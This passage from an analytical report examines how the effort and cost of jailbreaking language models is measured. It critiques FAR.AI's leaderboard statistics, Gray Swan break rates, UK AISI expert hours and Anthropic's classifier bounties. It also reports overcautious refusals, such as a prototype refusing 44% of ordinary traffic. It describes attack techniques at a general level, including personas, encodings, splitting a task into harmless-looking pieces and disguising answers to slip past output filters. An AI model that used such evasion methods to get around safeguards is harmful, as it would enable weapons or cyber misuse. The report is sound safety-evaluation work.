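The effort per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level of reasoning to 22.6 at the highest. *TRACE* (2026) offers a general way to express such a comparison. It divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort per success, so an attack that averages 20 queries per request and succeeds on a quarter of requests takes 80 queries per success. It then divides the effort per success with a defence by the effort per success without it. By the same measure, the highest level of reasoning scores about 2.1 relative to the lowest.

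With only 20 successes per level, the averages are imprecise. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, each average would have a standard error of about 22%. On that assumption, the three middle levels are indistinguishable, and the lowest and highest differ by only about two standard errors. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning requires the developer to spend extra compute on every query, including those from honest users.

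Attackers can sometimes weaken the defence by prompting the model to reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found o1-mini much more vulnerable to such prompts than o1-preview. A developer can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if the attacker cannot see the reasoning, but consistently less robust if the attacker can. Hiding the reasoning is therefore part of the defence, and Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract the hidden reasoning or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

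The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps most when an attacked input resembles the training data. In one experiment, less robust models also benefited when a weaker attack kept the inputs closer to that data. If this is right, a developer cannot replace adversarial training with longer reasoning, and an unfamiliar attack would weaken both defences at once.

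### The attacker's ability

All these exchange rates assume a particular attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker and the target across more than 600 pairs of language models. They first fine-tuned the attacking models not to refuse to help. Each attacker then used up to four attacks that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

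An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For most targets, the success rate fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of 62%, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve. They convert each score p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Their median curve, which leaves out four unusually robust models, is

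logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

The median curve predicts that an attacker scoring 62% will succeed on 68% of requests against a target scoring 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 7% against a target scoring 82%. Model families vary, and most Llama 3 models were harder to break than the curve suggests.

The curve does not prove that capability itself protects a model. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have spent more on safety training. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure defence by safety-training compute, but developers rarely disclose it. The four exceptions suggest that training matters a great deal. Three Llama 2 models and the smaller of the early Llama 3 models resisted much more capable attackers, while later Llama models followed the general trend. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that investment in safeguards drives improvement.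 However, Llama 2 models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which an attack success rate does not measure.

Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to human red-teamers, whom they assign a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The extended curve predicts that people will become less and less effective as models overtake them. This is a weak forecast, because the score measures academic knowledge. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology than to their scores in science and engineering. People who discover a trick on one request also apply it to all the others, which the four automated attacks did not do.

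Specialised training can also close the gap. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey since updated, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might not account for such attackers, but note that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer ones.

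When an automated red team finds almost nothing, the reason may be that it is less capable than the target. If the target is two logits ahead of the attacker in capability, the median curve predicts success on only 1.4% of requests.

### When attackers can rent a strong model

Panfilov and colleagues predict that an attacker whose ability stays the same will succeed less often as target models become more capable. If the attacker can rent or download a model as capable as the target, there is no capability gap, and the predicted success rate is 31% however capable both models become. If the attacker's model always lags by half a logit, for example by scoring 73% when the target scores 82%, the predicted rate stays at 16%. Rising capability therefore protects a model only to the extent that attackers cannot get the same capability. The release of a stronger open model may also reduce the effort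 needed to break older systems that have not changed.

A rented model might refuse to attack another one, so Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from theirs. But *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, a 2025 paper, found that unmodified reasoning models would attack other models, including some of their own generation, when given only written instructions. The same survey reports an overall success rate of 97% for the four attacking models in that study. This figure is not directly comparable with the 31% on the median curve, because the studies used different attackers and targets.

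In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent developed two collections of 200 attack prompts each, one against moderately protected models and the other against two models with stronger safety training. The two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours in total, with no human labelling or rented GPUs. On models the agent had not used for development, the first collection's average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the best existing set of prompts.

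That is 29 cents per prompt. If half the prompts succeeded against a model, each success would cost 58 cents by the formula in *TRACE*. The attacker could also reuse the prompts on other models for little more than the price of the queries.

*AgenticRed* (2026) estimates that one five-day search costs about $500 to $1,000. Nearly all of this is for the graphics processors that ran the attacker, the judge and the open target models. The commercial model that directed the search cost only about $10. The estimate is probably too high because it is based on exclusive use of the processors, which the researchers shared with other users.

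Neither figure includes the salaries of the researchers who designed the systems, a cost an attacker would avoid only by obtaining a finished system. The figures also aren't estimates of what a universal jailbreak of a well-defended commercial service would cost.

Developers can run the same searches before release. Adversarial training needs a supply of successful attacks, so searches that take less effort make both attack and defence easier. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way learned to resist the attacks they had seen and some close relatives, but the same string still worked when placed at the start of a prompt. A developer would need searches that find different kinds of attack, because training on thousands of variations of one kind could leave the others as easy as before.

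## Automated tests that put a price on a jailbreak

The cost estimates so far were for developing collections of attack prompts. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to price one universal jailbreak of a released commercial model, which is closer to what an attacker wants. They published the results in July 2026 as the AI Security Leaderboard. A universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,200.

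The $58 and $278 figures are based on actual spending and successful attacks. The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound, and it supports much weaker conclusions about the two models than it appears to.

### A hundred million combinations

The toolkit's 67 techniques fall into four groups. The 23 core strategies each disguise the harmful request. Another 21 techniques support the request without containing it, for example by giving the model a persona. The rest are 17 text transformations, such as encoding, and 6 follow-up messages to send after the first answer. A variant combines one core strategy with any number of supporting techniques, at most one transformation, and an optional follow-up.

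They could run only a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million possible variants. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specialised technical details with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. Running every variant on every request against four models would have taken about 2.2 million conversations, so the researchers filtered the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

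| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The next table counts each variant once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
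|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The variants chosen by an expert red-teamer succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, even though the expert had not tuned them to either model. The expert relied on a few techniques that had worked before, while the random variants included many that made no difference or reduced the chance of success. The expert's variants did best in the same domains as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds.

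Newer models were not always safer. The red-teamer's set included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had similar or larger numbers in the other four domains. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none in any domain.

### What the judges missed

Separate automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. To check the judges, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not real jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones.

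Missing so many real jailbreaks matters because a variant must score at least 75% to pass. If the judges missed successes at the same rate for every variant, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judges missed 33% of successes, even a variant that worked every time would score only about 67%.

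The misses cannot have been that evenly spread, since the judges accepted ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. But the judges probably rejected some variants that actually worked on 75% of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were indeed similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%.

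The researchers could not calculate a miss rate for the strongest models, because none of the 200 hand-labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak.

### From successes to dollars

The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search therefore cost about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. These amounts cover only API credits, the fees for using the models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

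An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. In simplified notation, their formula is

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × V/W × R.

The first factor, c, is the average price of one try, based on the length of the text and the developer's prices.

The expression in brackets is the average number of tries per variant. The attacker first tests a variant on 8 requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. If it passes this screen, the attacker continues to 103 tries in total to confirm that it is universal. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of tries needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a variant and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting one. If a share s = 0.1 of variants pass the screen, the average is 17.5 tries per variant.

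The attacker expects to go through V/W variants, where V is the number of variants in the test and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. If 20 of 1,000 would pass, the attacker goes through 50 on average. Each borderline variant adds less than one to W. For example, by the formula, a variant that worked on exactly 75% of requests has about a 37% chance of passing the full test.

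The last factor, R, corrects for near-duplicates. The researchers measure the overlap between two variants by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every variant uses. If n equally effective variants all overlap by the same share ρ, then R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For ten variants, R is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if they overlap by half, and 10 if they are identical, which cancels the advantage of finding ten.

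If a try costs 10 cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, 20 in 1,000 would pass both tests, and R is 2, the formula gives 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $175.

The correction for near-duplicates is hard to justify as part of a price. Timm and colleagues compare a group of similar jailbreaks to one slightly bigger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered needles. But if 20 of 1,000 variants work, an attacker who tries variants at random until one succeeds needs about 50 tries on average, even if all 20 are near-copies. The correction can also hide differences between models. With an overlap of half and everything else equal, a model with 100 working variants in 1,000 gets nearly the same estimated cost as a model with 10. R would make more sense as a measure of how easily a developer could fix the model, since blocking one idea might stop all of its near-copies.

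The formula's estimates for Grok range from $102 in the chemical domain to $206 in cyber. Those for Gemini range from $307 to $581. Grok's most expensive domain by this method is therefore cyber, which the launch post called its weakest on the basis of the $24 average. (Both ranges leave out biology, where the random search found nothing.)

The estimates also depend on how the attacker tests each variant. Without the quick screen, Gemini's cyber figure rises from $581 to $6,200. Requiring a higher success rate for a jailbreak to count as universal lowers the estimated cost, because a higher rate takes fewer tries to confirm. The order of the models stayed the same in all these variations, with Grok cheapest to jailbreak, then Gemini, and no finite estimate for the other two. The figures are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating what a jailbreak would actually cost.

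### What zero in a thousand shows

If no variant works, W is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues avoid this by setting W to about 3, a value taken from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

If each random draw has a probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in n draws is again (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This is about 5% when np is 3, so after n draws without a success, we can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 3/n. For 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a search of this size would find at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. If the rate were 0.1%, the search would find none 37% of the time.

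Even a rate as low as 0.3% would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the 100 million variants built from the same 67 techniques. The result for Claude and GPT is compatible with any number from zero up to that limit.

The figure of 300,000 also wrongly assumes that every variant was equally likely to be drawn. The program spread its draws evenly across the 23 core strategies, although some may allow many more combinations than others. The 0.3% limit therefore applies to the average rate across strategies, with each weighted equally. Working variants could make up much less than 0.3% of the whole pool if they were concentrated in strategies with few combinations, or more if they were in strategies with many.

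The even spread also left only about 43 draws for each strategy, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7% on any one strategy's success rate. The search could have missed a strategy in which one variant in 15 worked, and an attacker who used only that strategy would have found a jailbreak after about 15 draws. The combined result of all 1,000 draws does not rule this out, because a success rate of 7% in one strategy and zero in the other 22 averages to 0.3%.

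The red-teamer's 500 variants are probably better evidence about Claude and GPT than the 1,000 random ones. The rule of three does not strictly apply to them, because they are not a random sample. But the red-teamer's hit rate was at least 12 times the random rate on both weaker models. If that advantage had carried over, a random rate of 0.3% would have meant an expert rate of 3.6%, or about 18 universal jailbreaks among the 500. The red-teamer found none on either model. Either the random rate is well below 0.3%, or experience with weaker models helps little against stronger ones, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

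### One bound for every empty cell

The same bound of $14,200 appears wherever the random search found nothing. This includes all five domains for Claude and GPT, and biology for Grok and Gemini. On this measure, Grok is as secure in biology as Claude is in any domain.

Some evidence suggests that Grok and Gemini really are better protected in biology. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's filters blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's blocked at least 80%. In most other domains, both models' filters blocked few or no requests. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave explained that developers had started with biology, where their voluntary commitments were concentrated and the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer. But the judges also missed more jailbreaks in biology than in any other domain, so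 some of the apparent protection may be due to scoring errors.

Even if the protection is real, there is no reason it should be worth exactly the same amount on four different models. The identical figures suggest that the bound depends almost entirely on the design of the test rather than on the model. The formula gives a V/W of 1,000 divided by 3, or about 333 variants. Confirming each with 103 tries takes about 34,000 tries, so $14,200 comes to about 41 cents per try for every model. The random search on Grok cost at most about 9 cents per try, since about $3,700 paid for at least 40,000 tries.

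The quick screen should also have reduced the bound. If almost every variant fails the screen, the attacker makes about 8 tries per variant instead of 103, and the bound should fall to about $1,100. But Timm and colleagues give $14,200 with and without the screen. When they varied the screen from 1 to 30 requests, the bound stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. The reason is not clear from the printed formula. Perhaps they calculated the bound as if every variant would pass the screen, which would make it too high for models that reject nearly everything.

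A larger test that still found nothing would have produced a larger bound for the same models. With 10,000 random variants, the same calculation would have given $142,000. The bound also doesn't reflect near misses. A model that resisted almost every request would get the same figure as a model for which many variants had worked on 70% of requests, just below the threshold.

The $58 and the figure of more than $14,200 are also calculated differently. The $58 is total spending divided by successes. On that basis, the lower bound for a search would be about a third of the money spent on it, since at most three successes are plausible under the rule of three. For Grok in biology, that would be less than $1,200, because the random search on Grok cost about $3,700 for all five domains together. For Claude, the random search would have had to cost about $43,000 to give a bound of $14,200.

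### What the bound does and does not license

The technical report states that if a universal jailbreak exists, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 to find it. The statistics do not support this, because at best they set a lower limit on the average cost for attackers who draw variants the way the program did. Even if that average were exactly $14,200, half of these attackers would succeed for less than about $9,800, and one in ten for less than $1,500.

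One passage in the launch post is worded more carefully, saying that finding such a jailbreak "in this way" would likely cost more than $14,000. The words "in this way" are essential because an attacker who searches differently may pay far less, as the expert's higher hit rate on Grok and Gemini illustrates.

Other parts of the post are less precise. It summarises the result as "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000", which could suggest that FAR.AI had searched up to that price. It also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, but $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

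Timm and colleagues mainly wanted to set a minimum standard, a level of resistance to common attacks that any developer could reach with publicly described defences. A model that falls short is clearly insecure by their account, and one that passes may still be insecure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The most important caveat is that the researchers excluded adaptive attacks. Every variant is static, and even the follow-up messages are the same whatever the model answers. The researchers left adaptive attacks for later versions because running one against each model for every variant and request would have cost too much. They also write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. So the test leaves out the attacks that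 would matter most for the models with the $14,200 bound. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks a determined expert can break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks.

The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. One earlier study found that jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but more recent work found that this effect almost disappears in newer models. If some of the models tested do still lose accuracy when jailbroken, getting usable help from them would cost more than jailbreaking them.

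The dollar figures leave out the labour of building the toolkit and any accounts lost to bans, which makes attacks look cheaper than they are. Excluding adaptive attacks has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### A chance per attempt instead of a price

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, reports a different statistic, the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. It gives this rate for 54 models, separately for requests about chemical weapons and about biological weapons. The tracker covers models released after FAR.AI's July tests. In early December 2026, it listed the following rates for three models released in November.

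| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

This statistic is more useful than FAR.AI's for comparing strong models, because each of these models has a measured rate rather than just a bound. GPT-6.2 Astra resisted single attempts at chemical misuse about four times as well as Gemini 4 Neon did. All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas FAR.AI had found biology the best-protected domain. The two organisations used different models, requests and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a claim that developers protect biology best may depend on the test.

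A success rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate the price of a jailbreak. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average. But the experiments on repeated tries showed that some requests are much harder than others, which can make the average number of attempts far higher. A 1.4% success rate could also mean that each attack works occasionally, or that one attack in 70 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who learned which attack worked could keep using it, and a developer would urgently need to know about it. FAR.AI's method is designed to find such attacks, which an average over many attacks conceals.

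The rate also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan, which uses its competitions to collect attacks for its tests, reports that 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model. In the latest competition, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Competitors adapt their attacks to what the model does, so these rates include adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out. However, the rates don't show how much a successful competitor spent in total.

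Both approaches also ignore how safeguards affect honest users. A model that refused everything would have an unlimited price on FAR.AI's leaderboard and a 0% break rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that accounts for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses, including under common jailbreak techniques, with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. Harmless questions do trigger safeguards in practice. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a question about biology and switched him to a weaker model.

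A published price or break rate can also go out of date while the model keeps the same name. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in a single week in July. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. SecureBio repeated its tests on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most results were stable, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A change that makes a model answer more harmless questions could also make it easier to jailbreak, and checking this would require running the attacks again.

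## Expert hours needed to break a model

FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out attackers who adapt to a model's responses. UK AISI measures such attacks by timing its own experts. The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours, mentioned earlier, comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, both of which ended with a universal jailbreak.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but the two times cover different kinds of work. On the first model, an expert spent ten minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public. On the second, the team had to develop a new one. The ten minutes exclude the time someone had already spent inventing the public attack, so the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times as hard. It is good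 evidence that the second model's developer had dealt with the known attacks.

### Why some models take hours and others minutes

Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. Differences in general ability cannot explain this 30-fold gap, since both figures come from one model. UK AISI attributes such gaps to safeguards that target one subject, such as an extra monitoring model trained on biology. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to defend, since the developer can block more requests without annoying honest users. Even within a well-defended subject, some models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

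The time needed also varies between developers. Among recent models, one took about 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and another took about five hours. Models with downloadable weights took about as little time as the least protected commercial ones. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix a copy already on someone else's computer.

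Davies concludes that most of the progress has come from companies' investment in safeguards, not from more capable models. When he started this work, some people expected that a clever enough model would understand what an attacker was doing and refuse. To test this, his team compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public contest the team ran with Gray Swan. More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097).

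The contest measured ability rather than size, and a weak correlation across models from different companies could hide a stronger effect among equally protected models. The five hours and ten minutes on one model are therefore better evidence for Davies's conclusion. UK AISI also points out that capability can sometimes help the attacker. If a model can converse in a language or code that its weaker monitor does not understand, the monitor will miss the violation. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets resisted automated attackers better, but human experts with their own tools may not have the same difficulty.

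### Six hours in 2026

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure may therefore apply only to the earlier safeguards.

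The slight drop from seven hours for the earlier model to six for this one does not show that safeguards had got worse. The earlier figure was for biology and this one was for cyber, where protection used to be much weaker. The team had also improved, and Davies says it responds to each advance by the defenders with more sophisticated attacks. If a better-equipped team takes the same time, the model has probably become harder to break, so hours from different years cannot be compared directly.

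In its blog post titles up to late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute has not announced a newer figure for how long experts need to break a model. Limited access to models may be part of the reason, since eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that at least one leading developer withheld a model from the institute before release.

### Constitutional Classifiers: the prototype

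The most detailed public record of red-team hours covers a single family of Anthropic safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters placed around a model. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both filters are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. A written list of rules, the constitution, determines what the examples cover, so the developer can extend the filters to a new danger by editing the list and retraining.

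Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. They included professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

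In two months, no participant submitted a report that covered all ten questions, though nine of the 113 reports covered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best report covered five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Some of the higher scores were also doubtful, because participants had often rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless or produced very long answers that gained points through their length.

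One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the target itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, an attacker would get detailed answers for all ten only 0.6% of the time, though partial answers also help and an attacker may be able to fill some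 gaps from a textbook. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the choice of questions strongly affects how long a universal jailbreak takes.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a new version to block information about chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the bounty participants had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version.

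### The public challenge

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close to finding one, but had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several questions. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

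If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported many hours of effort and no universal jailbreak, as it had for the prototype. The total would have been about 2,600 hours if people had worked at a steady rate. The difference between the two tests could also be luck. If a crowd like this one finds a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, it would find none about 28% of the time in a test of 4,720 hours, the researchers' central estimate for the prototype.

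The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them.

### The 2026 successor

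Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept testing the older design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it passed a filter that checked the answer without the question. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that checks the question and answer together.

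This worked better but took more compute, so they added a lighter first check. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a full classifier.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

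| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

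The reduction in computing power is large and well established. Howe and colleagues had found that each extra unit of computing power spent on adversarial training added less protection than the one before. Here, a design change improved protection using a small fraction of the computing power.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and giving participants sample questions with their marking schemes.

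Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Bounty participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the older pair of filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the single filter, after 100 hours.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme broke that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone relying on the bounty alone would have concluded that the system had no universal jailbreak, or at least none that attackers could feasibly find. The paper reports no such break of the final design.

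### Seventy-four hours with one firm

Developers also hire specialist firms to test models before release. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The firm sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy permitted everything Fable 5.1 had written. In one case, the model had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the overall goal. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack, but a weaker model supplied the most dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results unaided.

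A time to first success means little until both sides agree on what counts as a success. By Anthropic's standard, the testers had not succeeded after 74 hours, so the result is censored at that point. If any session that ends in a working attack counts, they succeeded four times. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported a similar disagreement over Fable 5, in which Anthropic denied that a hacker's claimed break was a real jailbreak.

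Two other outside tests of Fable 5.1 had similar results, but their organisers counted prompts or queries instead of hours. The firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

### What goes into an hour

Some of these hours are estimates. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted every period in which a participant sent a message, and calibrated the total against participants' own reports. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is from the bottom of that range. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the calibrated estimate too high. The logs alone undercount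 the hours because they omit time spent thinking or reading about attacks without sending a message.

UK AISI's hours are also ambiguous. The New York Times describes four UK AISI experts working together on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. They eventually succeeded by using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. Four people working for six hours use 24 hours of labour, but the published accounts of the GPT-5.5 test don't specify whether its "six hours" is elapsed time or total labour. They also don't specify whether the figure includes time when an algorithm runs alone.

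Automation lets an expert do much more in an hour. Participants in the public challenge exchanged about 80 messages an hour, and Trajectory Labs sent about 90 requests an hour, but a program can send thousands. In February 2026, the UK institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Once a team has such a tool, its next test may take only a few expert hours.

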